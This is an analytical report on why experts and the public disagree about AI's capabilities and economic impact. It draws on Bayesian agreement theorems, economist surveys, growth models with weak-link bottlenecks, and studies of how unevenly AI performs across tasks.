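The proof is short. What is common knowledge between the two people leaves a range of possibilities open. The first person could have learned various things within that range, but their estimate is common knowledge, so it must be the same whichever one they learned. Averaging over all these cases therefore gives that same estimate as the probability given only the common knowledge. The second person's estimate equals this probability by the same reasoning, so the two estimates are equal.

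Two people can know each other's estimates and still disagree. Aumann showed this with an example of four equally likely possibilities, which can be restated as a card game. Someone draws a card numbered from 1 to 4 and asks Ann and Ben how likely it is to be a 1 or a 4. Ann always learns whether the card is in the lower or the upper pair, and Ben always learns whether it is a 4. Suppose the card is a 1. Ann knows that it is a 1 or a 2, so she answers 1/2. Ben knows only that it is not a 4, so he answers 1/3.

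Ann and Ben disagree even though each can work out the other's answer. Ben can't rule out a 3, and if the card were a 3, Ann would not know whether he had seen a 4. They reach agreement by saying their answers aloud. If the card were a 3, Ann would learn from Ben's answer of 1/3 that it was not a 4, so she would know it was a 3 and change her answer to zero. She says 1/2 again instead, so Ben rules out the 3 and moves to 1/2 as well.

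Conversations about AI are usually less informative, as another of Aumann's examples suggests. Two people start with a flat prior about how often a coin lands heads. Each tosses it four times, and one gets three heads while the other gets one. They estimate the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3 and 1/3. If they share only these estimates, neither can tell how much evidence the other has, since a single toss that landed heads would also have produced an estimate of 2/3. Each may therefore give more weight to their own tosses, and they would have to keep exchanging revised estimates to be sure of agreeing. Similarly, someone who says only that AI is "about 80% reliable" doesn't tell listeners how much evidence the estimate is based on.

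The theorem also requires a shared prior. The economist John Harsanyi held that people who had always received exactly the same information would have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann noticed that his own result might be evidence against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions do disagree heartily. He did not think this evidence was conclusive, because even these people may suspect each other of systematic bias. Sharing a prior may not be enough if people don't know that they share it. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* points out that the usual argument for common priors does not show that people know what the common prior is.

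So the theorem allows for both explanations of the dispute over AI. The two sides may have different priors, or they may share a prior but have different evidence, and either have not managed to convey it or do not trust each other's. Their continued disagreement cannot show which explanation is correct.

### When shared evidence is enough

Other results concern people who have different priors but see the same evidence. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* sets out a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins about two people who watch the same endless stream of data. Their forecasts of the rest of the stream converge if their priors meet a condition called absolute continuity. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in “Merging of Opinions” and “Rational Learning”*, put the condition simply as agreement on which events are possible.

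The optimist and the pessimist from the previous section meet this condition, because each of them allowed for every success rate. A person who is certain that no machine could ever think fails it, because they assign zero probability to a thinking machine, and no amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero. Certainty can also prevent agreement between people who both accept that any particular run of successes and failures could happen. If one is sure that AI succeeds at exactly 60% of tasks and the other is sure that it is exactly 40%, they will never converge, because neither has left room to learn that the rate is something else.

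*Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016), discussed in the previous section, shows that even the right priors don't guarantee agreement if people are slightly unsure how the evidence was produced.

A limited amount of evidence can even drive rational people further apart. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, give the example of two polling experts and an election in which two parties each choose between two candidates in a primary. One expert gives the first party a 42% chance of winning the election and the other gives it 58%. Both then learn who won the primaries and update their estimates without making a mistake. The first expert thinks the first party picked its weaker candidate and lowers the estimate to 33%, while the second thinks it picked its stronger one and raises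 the estimate to 67%.

Nielsen and Stewart prove that two people with different estimates move apart in this way exactly when the one with the lower estimate thinks the evidence counts against the hypothesis and the one with the higher estimate thinks it counts in favour. People can easily interpret news about AI in these opposite ways. Suppose a company announces that its latest model is too dangerous to release. A technologist may take this as a sign that the model is very capable, while an economist may suspect that a company with a disappointing model would be more likely to make such an announcement. The table of odds was for two people who agree on how strong each piece of evidence is, but these two disagree even about whether the evidence counts for or against the hypothesis.

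### Are priors just older samples?

The previous section counted only results from AI systems as part of a person's sample and treated their other experiences as part of their prior. One could object, drawing on Clancy's phrase about a lifetime of evidence, that this line is arbitrary because priors come from experience too. An economist's 5% comes from years of reading about slow technologies, and a technologist's 50% may come from years of watching computers improve. If so, the two still disagree because they have seen different things, though they saw them earlier and few of those things were AI.

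Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, asks people to consider where their priors came from. Suppose two astronomers have the same data, but one believes that the universe is finite and the other that it is infinite, and they attribute this to different priors. Hanson shows that neither can consistently believe that their priors were just as likely to have been swapped, whatever the size of the universe. Each has to believe that their own prior follows the truth in a way that the other's does not.

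That is hard to believe about the usual sources of people's attitudes. If a woman is more optimistic than her sister because of a gene, she has no reason to think the gene went to whichever sister would turn out to be right. Hanson considers what a person would believe if they started out not knowing which prior each person would get, and then learned who got which. His condition is that the person's actual prior should match that belief. Under this condition, people who agree enough about where their priors came from must have the same priors. Hanson treats anything a person has learned as information, not as part of the prior.

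Not everyone has to accept this condition, since it asks people to have consistent beliefs about a time before they had any. But it helps separate the differences in what people call their priors on AI into old evidence, which they could in principle share, and something like temperament. Fisher and Severini report that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton attributes the difference between techno-utopians and techno-pessimists to mood, and says that he worries because he is "mildly depressed". He was talking about whether AI will turn out well, not how fast it will improve. Still, anyone who accepted such an explanation of their own forecast would have little reason to trust the part that came from their mood.

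The objection is therefore largely right about where priors come from. But the two explanations are still different, because they call for different remedies. Someone who thinks little of AI because they tried an old chatbot on a few emails can learn a lot from a week with a new agent. The economist who starts at 5% because electricity took decades to spread will learn much less from that week, since they will see almost nothing of how fast companies reorganise or regulators give permission.

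Suppose both the economist and the technologist think that a new AI system has a 95% chance of passing a hard programming test if a rapid economic transformation is coming, and a 90% chance if it is not. A pass then multiplies the odds of a transformation by only 95 ÷ 90, or about 1.06. The economist would need 55 independent passes to get past 50%, compared with five pieces of the stronger evidence. In practice even 55 would not be enough, because different programming tests provide much the same information.

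The technologist would have a better chance of changing the economist's mind by arguing about the 18 technologies. They could check whether the newer ones spread faster, or look at what slowed some of them and whether AI faces the same obstacles. This is harder than trying a new system, partly because few people could list the experiences that gave them their starting beliefs. The technical and the everyday observer could reweight their results because they had recorded them by type of task, but nobody has kept such records of a lifetime of impressions about how the world changes.

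## The case that observers differ over what capability leads to

Someone who expects AI to add 0.1% a year to economic growth and someone who expects it to add 30% may disagree about what AI will be able to do, or about how the same capabilities would affect the economy. The economist Tom Cunningham thinks they mostly disagree about what AI will be able to do. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, quote his conclusion that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics", but report a survey that led them to the opposite conclusion.

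If Cunningham is right, people who disagree about growth mainly disagree about what AI will be able to do, perhaps because they have seen it do different tasks. But if Karger and colleagues are right, two economists could watch AI do the same tasks for years and still disagree about growth.

### Different AI or different economics

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 forecasts and the assumptions behind them. The lowest is by Daron Acemoglu, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics. He assumed that AI could help with 20% of the tasks in the US economy and that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years. AI would then affect 4.6% of all tasks and save 27% of the labour cost on each. He concluded that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.71% over ten years, or 0.07% a year.

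Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh made one of the highest forecasts. They assumed that AI would be able to do every task within 20 years, and found that growth would reach about 18% a year. Acemoglu and Korinek clearly have very different AI in mind. According to AI Frontiers, too, three questions explain the range of forecasts, and the first is which jobs AI can automate.

Acemoglu's method is only meant for small changes, but stretching it gives a rough idea of how much of the gap comes from different assumptions about what AI can do. If AI affected every task instead of 4.6% of them, productivity would rise by about 15% over ten years. If it also saved all of the labour in each task, the gain would be about 57%, or 4.6% a year. Assuming better AI therefore closes a good part of the gap, but 4.6% a year is still far below 18%. In Korinek and Suh's model, growth speeds up because comparatively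 abundant machines replace scarce workers, which is a claim about economics. Acemoglu's 23% is also partly an economic claim, because it depends on what firms will find profitable as well as on what AI can do.

### What the economists said

Karger and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds of disagreement by asking people what would happen to the economy if AI reached a given level. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 27 people who worked at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey took eight hours on average.

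Respondents read three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robo-taxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, writes books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, and can help in any home or factory. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. The scenarios covered what AI could do, and the researchers reminded respondents that regulation or social norms might delay its use.

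On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Their median forecast for annual growth up to 2030 was 2.0% if the slow scenario came true, 2.6% if the moderate one did and 3.3% if the rapid one did.

Even in the rapid scenario, the economists' median forecast for growth in the late 2040s was 3.5%, only about one percentage point above the recent rate of 2.4%. The superforecasters' median was 4.0%, and that of the AI experts (the company staff and policy researchers together) was 5.3%. No group's median was close to 30%. The economists did expect a large change in work if AI advanced rapidly, with the share of adults who have or are looking for a job falling from 62.6% at the start of 2025 to 55.0% in 2050.

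To explain their growth forecasts, the economists most often wrote that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly, citing electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. The belief that technologies spread slowly is the same starting belief that kept the economist in the previous section at 5%. So when people disagree about what AI will lead to, it may well be because of their priors about the economy rather than about AI.

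### Where the spread comes from

Karger and colleagues then worked out how much of the spread in the forecasts came from disagreement about AI. They measured the spread by its variance, because variance can be split into parts that add up to the total. Some of the variance comes from disagreement between economists, and the rest comes from each economist's own uncertainty. For example, one economist may think that anything from 1% to 4% growth is quite possible. Both the disagreement and the uncertainty can be about which scenario will occur or about what will happen within it.

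| Source of the spread in economists' forecasts | GDP growth, 2030 | Labour force participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome within a scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Own uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will occur | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the spread in the growth forecasts comes from uncertainty, and 16.4% comes from disagreement. Of those 16.4 percentage points, 16.1 are disagreement about what will happen within a scenario and 0.3 are disagreement about which scenario will occur. The researchers found the same pattern for other outcomes, such as unemployment and inequality, and in the other groups of respondents.

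The 0.3% looks like strong evidence against Cunningham, but it depends on how much extra growth the economists expected in the rapid scenario as well as how much they disagreed about its probability. The standard deviation of all the possible growth rates is 1.49 percentage points. On that scale, disagreement within scenarios amounts to about 0.6 points and disagreement about which scenario will occur to about 0.08. The figures imply that the economists expected about one point more growth in the rapid scenario than otherwise, and that their probabilities for that scenario typically differed by about 8 percentage points, which gives 8% of one point, or 0.08 points.

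Disagreement about AI progress hardly affects these growth forecasts because the economists think AI progress will hardly affect growth. If they had agreed that rapid progress would add 20 points to growth, the same differences in probability would have spread their forecasts by about 1.6 points, and they would have disagreed mainly about AI progress. Cunningham could still be right about people who agree that sufficiently advanced AI would cause explosive growth.

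The survey also compares economists with people who work on AI, and this comparison does count against him. The middle half of the AI experts gave the rapid scenario a 5% to 20% probability, and the middle half of the economists gave it 7% to 20%. The two groups expected similar AI in 2030, but the AI experts expected it to raise growth more by 2050.

The AI experts who took part may not be typical, though. The researchers invited 4,866 experts of all kinds and got usable answers from 121. They acknowledge they may have missed the people in the industry with the most extreme views, who make the most dramatic forecasts. They also suspect that respondents stayed too close to the historical data, which the survey displayed prominently.

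Some economists have since taken a more dramatic view in public. In July 2026 more than 200 people, among them 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time (printed in full by Axios). Korinek, who helped to organise the statement, remarked that "we are driving in the fog" (Lichtenberg 2026). An economist could sign it and still forecast growth of 2.5%, because it describes only what could happen. That fits the survey, in which uncertainty made up more than four-fifths of the spread in the growth forecasts.

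### What the scenarios leave out

Respondents who imagined different AI could look as if they disagreed about its economic effects. One reason is that the calculation combines the slow and moderate scenarios, because the researchers asked for a full range of outcomes only for the rapid scenario and for the future overall. The economists disagreed most about how likely the slow scenario was. A quarter gave it a probability of 16.8% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. The calculation counts this disagreement about AI as disagreement about its effects. The error is probably small for growth, since moving an economist from 16.8% to 60% would lower their growth forecast by only about 0.3 points.

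A more serious problem for this report's question is that each scenario sets the level of AI in research, problem-solving, creativity, independent work and robotics together. The sampling explanation depends on AI being much better at some tasks than at others, and the scenarios largely exclude that possibility. Someone who expected AI in 2030 to program better than anyone but to be very bad at using a dishwasher had to choose whichever scenario fitted best overall.

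For example, suppose two economists agree that growth rises by half a percentage point for every 10% of the nation's work that AI can do. One reads the rapid scenario and pictures AI doing 60% of all work, in offices and factories. The other doubts that robots will be so capable and pictures only 30%, nearly all of it in offices. The first therefore forecasts 3 extra points of growth, and the second forecasts 1.5. The survey would record a 1.5-point disagreement about the effects of AI, although the economists disagree only about which tasks AI can do.

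Karger and colleagues recognise this problem but think it made little difference. In their written explanations, most respondents who departed from the scenarios assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. This rules out wild differences in what people pictured, but not the difference in the example, where one economist took the scenario literally and the other doubted the robots. The researchers could find out how much that difference matters by asking each respondent what share of various kinds of work they had pictured AI doing.

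The survey also had no question about what AI could already do, and the best evidence for the sampling explanation is about disagreement on that question. So the survey's results are compatible with programmers and editors disagreeing about today's AI because they see it do different tasks, while economists disagree about growth for other reasons.

### Weak links

One of those reasons is the belief that a few slow tasks can hold back everything else. Suppose a project consists of ten tasks that a person does one after another, each taking an hour. AI makes nine of them ten times faster and doesn't help with the tenth. The nine now take 0.9 hours and the tenth still takes one, so the project takes 1.9 hours instead of ten, which is about 5.3 times faster. Even if the nine tasks took no time, the project would still take an hour, so speeding up those nine can never make it more than ten times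 faster.

Economists call the tenth task a weak link. Conversable Economist reports Charles Jones's example that people have about 100 million times as much computing power on their desks as the best computers offered in the early 1970s, but are nowhere near 100 million times as productive. Jones (2026) explains in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can invert matrices, a common calculation, very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

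Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, built this idea into the growth model that Clancy discusses. Every task in the model is essential, so total output stays finite even if some tasks are done in infinite amounts. They found that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the US private business sector would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023, even with the later improvements in machines. These figures depend on data about which tasks firms automated and when, which Jones and Tonetti got by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research, a method they call a "heroic measurement".

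The growth forecasts depend on how fast automation spreads. If it continues at its past pace, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth becomes infinite around 2060, which is impossible in a real economy. Growth explodes only after machines have taken over the last weak links, the tasks that hold back total output.

Two people can agree about how well AI does every single task and still disagree about the total. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for the most research an economy could do with unlimited computing power while some tasks still need people:

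L × (1 − α)^(−1 ÷ (1 − σ))

Here L is the amount of human labour, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is 0, it can't do so at all. If AI can do nine tasks out of ten, the limit is 10 times L when σ is 0, as in the example of the project, and 100 times L when σ is 0.5.

Suppose, for example, that AI speeds up every step of drug development except testing drugs on patients. One person thinks each new drug will need as many trials as before, so progress will soon slow down. Another thinks AI will choose better drugs to test, so fewer trials will fail and the same number of trials will produce more medicines. They could agree about everything AI can do in the laboratory and still expect very different numbers of new drugs.

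Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks the two camps differ largely because economists take weak links so seriously. He objects that in Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve all tasks in the same general way, whereas companies would have strong reasons to work on whichever task was holding them back. He also doubts the model's assumption that research will go on producing ideas in the same way once AI takes part. He admits he has no better model.

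Others accept that weak links exist but think AI will overcome them sooner. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. Bayesian Investor questions how much weak links will hold back growth, but also expects automation to come earlier than Jones does. Their dispute about weak links is therefore partly about what AI will be able to do and when.

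The example of the ten tasks shows why disagreements about AI's capability are hard to separate from disagreements about its effects. If AI makes nine tasks 100 times faster but does not speed up the tenth, the project becomes about nine times faster. If it speeds up the tenth by as much, the project becomes 100 times faster. A growth forecast can therefore depend mostly on the tasks that AI does worst. Someone who has only seen AI do the first nine tasks knows little about how well it would do the tenth, and may not realise that the tenth exists. Two people who seem to disagree about economics may be making different guesses about how well AI would do a task that neither has seen it attempt.

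### Arguments about AI risk

People argue about the risks AI will lead to as well as its effect on economic growth. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about those risks between April 2018 and March 2026. They used AI models to break each argument into a conclusion and its premises, including unstated ones. Two models worked separately and a third combined their results. Two people then checked 200 arguments and found nothing the models had made up.

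The researchers sorted the premises into definitions, facts about the present or past, forecasts, causal claims and value judgements. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made a causal claim, for example, when he said that personal AI assistants would block attempts at manipulation much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. The researchers paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk, the risk that AI could wipe out humanity, with every pessimistic one by a different speaker. This gave them 7,526 pairs of conclusions that one person could not consistently believe. For each pair, they looked for contradictions between the premises and set aside any that would disappear if another were resolved.

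About two-thirds of the remaining contradictions were about causal claims (40.1%) or forecasts (25.7%). Only 19.0% were about facts, although facts made up 38.6% of the premises, and 11.1% were about value judgements. The pattern was similar in arguments about jobs, where 47.8% of the contradictions were about forecasts, 37.8% about causal claims and 7.5% about facts.

The investor Ray Dalio and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both expected AI to eliminate jobs, but they disagreed about whether the gains would be widely shared and whether displaced workers would recover without government help. Their disagreement fits the idea that people differ over AI's consequences. However, Dalio gave his interview in 2019 and Altman in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, so they were talking about quite different AI systems.

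Not all of the two-thirds supports that idea, because many forecasts are about AI itself. Koçak and colleagues compared LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligent AI permanently. The two agreed about the current state of the technology, and both considered human extinction unacceptable. They disagreed about whether people could recover from a catastrophic failure, which is a question about consequences. They also disagreed about whether AI would improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, which is a question about AI progress.

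The researchers counted a contradiction only when two speakers made incompatible claims about the same thing, so a programmer and an editor who each described only their own work would not have counted. If the two then drew opposite conclusions about AI's future, the researchers would probably have counted those as forecasts. The small share of contradictions about facts therefore may not be evidence against the sampling explanation, even though people who have seen AI do different tasks would probably disagree about what it can do.

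## How uneven AI performance is across tasks

Seeing AI do different tasks can lead people to disagree only if it does much better at some people's tasks than at others'. The success rates in the model of the technical and the everyday observer, 90% on one kind of task and 50% on the other, were invented. An early experiment on management consultants found a real difference, large enough that AI helped with some work and hindered other work.

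### The experiment that named the frontier

In 2023, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues gave 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group work much like their daily work for the study *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. One exercise consisted of 18 tasks in inventing a product and bringing it to market, which called for ideas, analysis and persuasive writing. The other was a single difficult case about brand strategy that required reconciling a spreadsheet with subtle clues in interview notes.

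Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports that consultants who used GPT-4 on the product completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that human graders rated about 32% higher. Consultants who had scored in the lower half on an earlier test improved by 31%, and those in the upper half by 11%.

The consultants did worse on the brand case when they used AI. Without it, 84.5% answered correctly. With GPT-4, 70.6% did, and with both GPT-4 and the introduction to prompts, only 60% did. GPT-4 handled the numbers correctly but missed the decisive point in the interviews, and the consultants tended to accept its wrong answer.

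Nothing in the case showed the consultants that it was beyond GPT-4. A consultant who never learned the right answer might have remembered the case as another success for GPT-4. People's impressions of AI can therefore be too favourable, as well as based on too narrow a range of tasks.

GPT-4 was three years old by the time *Organization Science* published the experiment in March 2026, so its failure doesn't show how a current system would do on the same case. The count of 18 tasks against one also doesn't show how often consultants met such failures, because the researchers had created the assignments themselves.

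Both assignments are also part of the same job, so consultants who did some of each would have had little reason to disagree. Whether uneven performance leads people in different jobs to disagree depends on what causes it.

### Why AI is better at some tasks

Much of AI's recent progress in mathematics and programming comes from reinforcement learning. An AI system attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. A computer can score programming attempts by running tests on the code, so developers can use an enormous number of them in training.

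Many other tasks have no such marker. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, an October 2025 talk, Toner gives the example of business strategy, where it may take years to find out what worked. Another of her examples is planning a child's summer around camps of different lengths, considering reviews and where the child's friends are going. The planning isn't intellectually taxing, but it would be hard to write a program that marks the result.

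*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) cites a "verifier's rule" that Wei proposed in 2025: the easier it is to check the result of a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. The rule helps explain why programmers and mathematicians have seen so much progress. It also predicts that AI will progress more in some jobs than in others, since some contain far more checkable tasks.

Companies also work hardest on the tasks that customers pay well for, as Karpathy pointed out in his post about the two groups. Some benchmarks now focus on commercially valuable tasks too. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, finance and cybersecurity. Kan and colleagues deliberately left out government and real estate because they wanted to follow AI where it will have the most impact, and they thought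 many tasks already didn't justify the price of the best models. That choice is reasonable for an investor, but a civil servant would learn little from this benchmark about AI in their own work.

Toner gives other reasons for AI's uneven performance that have less to do with training. A programmer can paste a code base into an AI system as text, but a colleague of Toner's who manages research grants has to use several awkward university websites, know which guidance is out of date and know whom to phone when something goes wrong. In some settings, people such as hackers or a military enemy try to make the AI fail, while a scientist and a few students have no such opponents. Some work that looks like office work is also partly physical. An event planner can do most of the job online but may still need to walk round the venue.

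In June 2026, Anthropic played down the difference between work that can be checked and work that can't in *When AI builds itself*. It said every capability it can measure has followed the same curve so far, including "squishier" ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, thinks people consistently make big mistakes when they forecast AGI. He lists 14 in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, including treating AI research as just hill-climbing (a series of small measurable improvements) and extrapolating trends that have no clear finish line.

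Anthropic's own figures allow a rough check of whether work that is hard to check really follows the same curve:

| What Claude did | Earlier result | Later result | How Anthropic judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up code that trains a small AI model | About 3 times faster (May 2025) | About 52 times faster (April 2026) | Timing and correctness checks |
| Complete the most open-ended programming tasks | About 26% (November 2025) | 76% (May 2026) | Another copy of Claude |
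| Suggest a better next step in research than a person had taken | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) | Another copy of Claude |

A task can be open-ended and still be easy to check, so the 50-point rise on open-ended tasks may be weaker evidence for Anthropic's view than it looks. In the company's example, an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the setting responsible in about two hours. The task was open-ended because nobody had told Claude where to look, but the fix was easy to check because anyone could see whether the crashes had stopped.

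It is harder to check whether Claude has chosen a good next step in research, and its performance there improved less. The odds of success on the open-ended tasks rose by a factor of about nine in six months, while the odds of choosing a better step rose by a factor of about 1.7 in five months. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic used 129 moments at which it already knew that the researcher had taken a detour, and with so few cases each percentage could be off by eight or nine points. Even so, these figures suggest that Claude has improved more slowly at work that is harder to check. Anthropic acknowledges that large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue.

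### Putting a number on unevenness

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a paper from Google DeepMind, propose a way to measure how uneven an AI model is. For each task, they subtract the average human score from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation. The result, called z, is the number of standard deviations by which the model is above or below the average person. They cap it at, for example, 3 in either direction so that one superhuman score doesn't swamp the rest. The list of these values is the model's jaggedness profile, and their standard deviation is its jaggedness index:

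J = √[(1 ÷ N) × Σ(zᵢ − z̄)²]

Here N is the number of tasks, zᵢ is the capped value for task i and z̄ is the average of these values. A model that is equally far above people on every task, or equally far below them on every task, has an index of 0.

One example compares Gemini 2.5 Pro with people on two tasks, using z, the number of standard deviations by which the model's score is above or below the human average. On a mathematics contest, people averaged 6.24 points with a standard deviation of 3.5, and the model scored 13.20, so its z was (13.20 − 6.24) ÷ 3.5 = 1.99. On a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-1, people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, and the model scored 41%, so its z was −1.02.

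| Model | z in mathematics | z on visual puzzles | Average z | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro placed in roughly the top 3% of human experts on the mathematics but in roughly the bottom 16% of people on the puzzles. That gap is large enough that someone who saw only the mathematics would judge the model differently from someone who saw only the puzzles. The next version was above average at both, and less uneven because it had improved more at the puzzles.

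This is a worked example, not a survey of what Gemini can do. With two tasks, the index is half the distance between them, so a different pair could have given almost any result. A jaggedness index therefore depends on which tasks people choose for it, just as the technical and the everyday observer's views of AI depend on which tasks they see. The cap can also hide differences. A model that was 10 standard deviations above people in mathematics and 3 above them on puzzles would count as 3 on both and have an index of 0, although it would astonish a mathematician far more than a puzzle-solver.

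Morris and colleagues also suggest comparing a model's measured profile with the profile its users perceive. This would be a good test of why people disagree about AI, though it wasn't designed for that purpose. If programmers and editors perceived different profiles, and each group's perceptions matched the model's measured performance on that group's tasks, that would be good evidence for the sampling explanation.

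### How far apart the fields are

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the system completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons for several fields from nine existing benchmarks. For scientific questions, mathematics contests and programming, the best systems had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. For using a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing about as fast.

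Suppose the horizon is 100 minutes for programming and two minutes, or 50 times shorter, for operating a computer, and that both double every four months. A year later, they will be 800 minutes and 16 minutes. A programmer will say that AI can do more than a day's work, while an office administrator will say it can do about 15 minutes of work, although both will have seen an eightfold improvement. A 50-fold increase takes between five and six doublings, so the administrator's tasks are just under two years behind the programmer's, which matches METR's estimate.

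If AI performs better in some fields than others but improves at about the same rate in all of them, people who see it do different tasks should disagree about what it can do now but agree more about how fast it is improving. This may help explain why the Claude users in Anthropic's survey disagreed about what AI could do today but expected similar progress over the next year.

Other fields do not fit this pattern. Tesla's self-driving software improved by only about 0.6 doublings a year. At that rate, its performance grows about 2.3-fold in two years, while a horizon that doubles every four months grows 64-fold. Someone who mainly experiences AI through a car would therefore have good reason to think progress is slow.

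METR's data are from July 2025, so the performance levels are badly out of date, and the gaps between fields may be too. Most of the benchmarks cover fields where AI was already fairly good. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, hardly appear in them. METR also expects benchmark tasks to be easier for AI than real tasks, because benchmarks are almost always cheap to run and mark, and developers can easily train on them. All of this probably makes AI's performance look more even than it is.

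AI performance also varies widely within a single field. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports how GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, did on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Two programmers who gave it tasks of the same length could therefore have had completely different experiences.

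The two programmers will end up agreeing if those differences fall at random, because they will average out over a few hundred tasks, but not if one programmer keeps getting the kind of task that GPT-5 always failed. Some of the evidence also rests on few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's tasks took between one and four hours, the range in which METR had measured most of the progress of 2025. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so the best-known measure of AI progress has few tasks left that can measure the newest systems.

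People may also disagree because they need different levels of reliability. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* notes that the tasks AI can complete with 80% success are several times shorter than those it can complete with 50% success. An engineer who can quickly discard a failed attempt might judge the same results differently from an accountant who cannot risk one.

### Why users meet the gaps so often

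*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) offers an explanation for why a benchmark can suggest that a system is reliable while its users keep running into failures. In the paper's model, all tasks lie along a line, and neighbouring tasks have similar answers. The AI has the right answers at scattered points and estimates the answers in between by drawing a straight line from one known answer to the next. Its estimates are good near a known point and worst halfway between two. If a task lies at distance *a* from one known point and *b* from the other, the expected squared error is *ab* ÷ (*a* + *b*).

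Gans compares this to a bridge whose planks sag between its supports. Half the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres. The expected squared error is 1 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 in the middle of a short span and 4 × 4 ÷ 8 = 2 in the middle of a long one, four times as much.

If a bridge has equal numbers of 2-metre and 8-metre spans, the average span is 5 metres long. But someone walking across spends 2 metres of every 10 on a short span and 8 on a long one, so the average length of the span under their feet is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. Likewise, a long gap takes up more of the line, so a task chosen at random is more likely to fall into it. In the full model, where gap lengths vary at random, the average gap that a user meets is exactly twice as long as the average gap overall.

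Suppose the walker trusts the bridge only when the spans average less than 6 metres. The bridge seems safe by the engineer's average of 5 metres, but not by the walker's own experience. Doubling the number of supports shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres. The walker now experiences an average of 3.4 metres and can trust the bridge, but still spends 80% of the time on the longer spans. Improving AI in this way makes it more reliable on every task but leaves it just as uneven.

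The figure of 6.8 metres is correct only if people's tasks are spread evenly along the line. They probably aren't, because developers add the most knowledge where they expect the most customers. A programmer who spends 80% of the time on short spans and 20% on long ones experiences an average span of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2 metres, which is shorter than the engineer's average. A grant manager whose tasks all fall on long spans experiences 8 metres. If both have a limit of 6 metres, the programmer should use the AI and the grant manager should not, and neither is wrong about the bridge.

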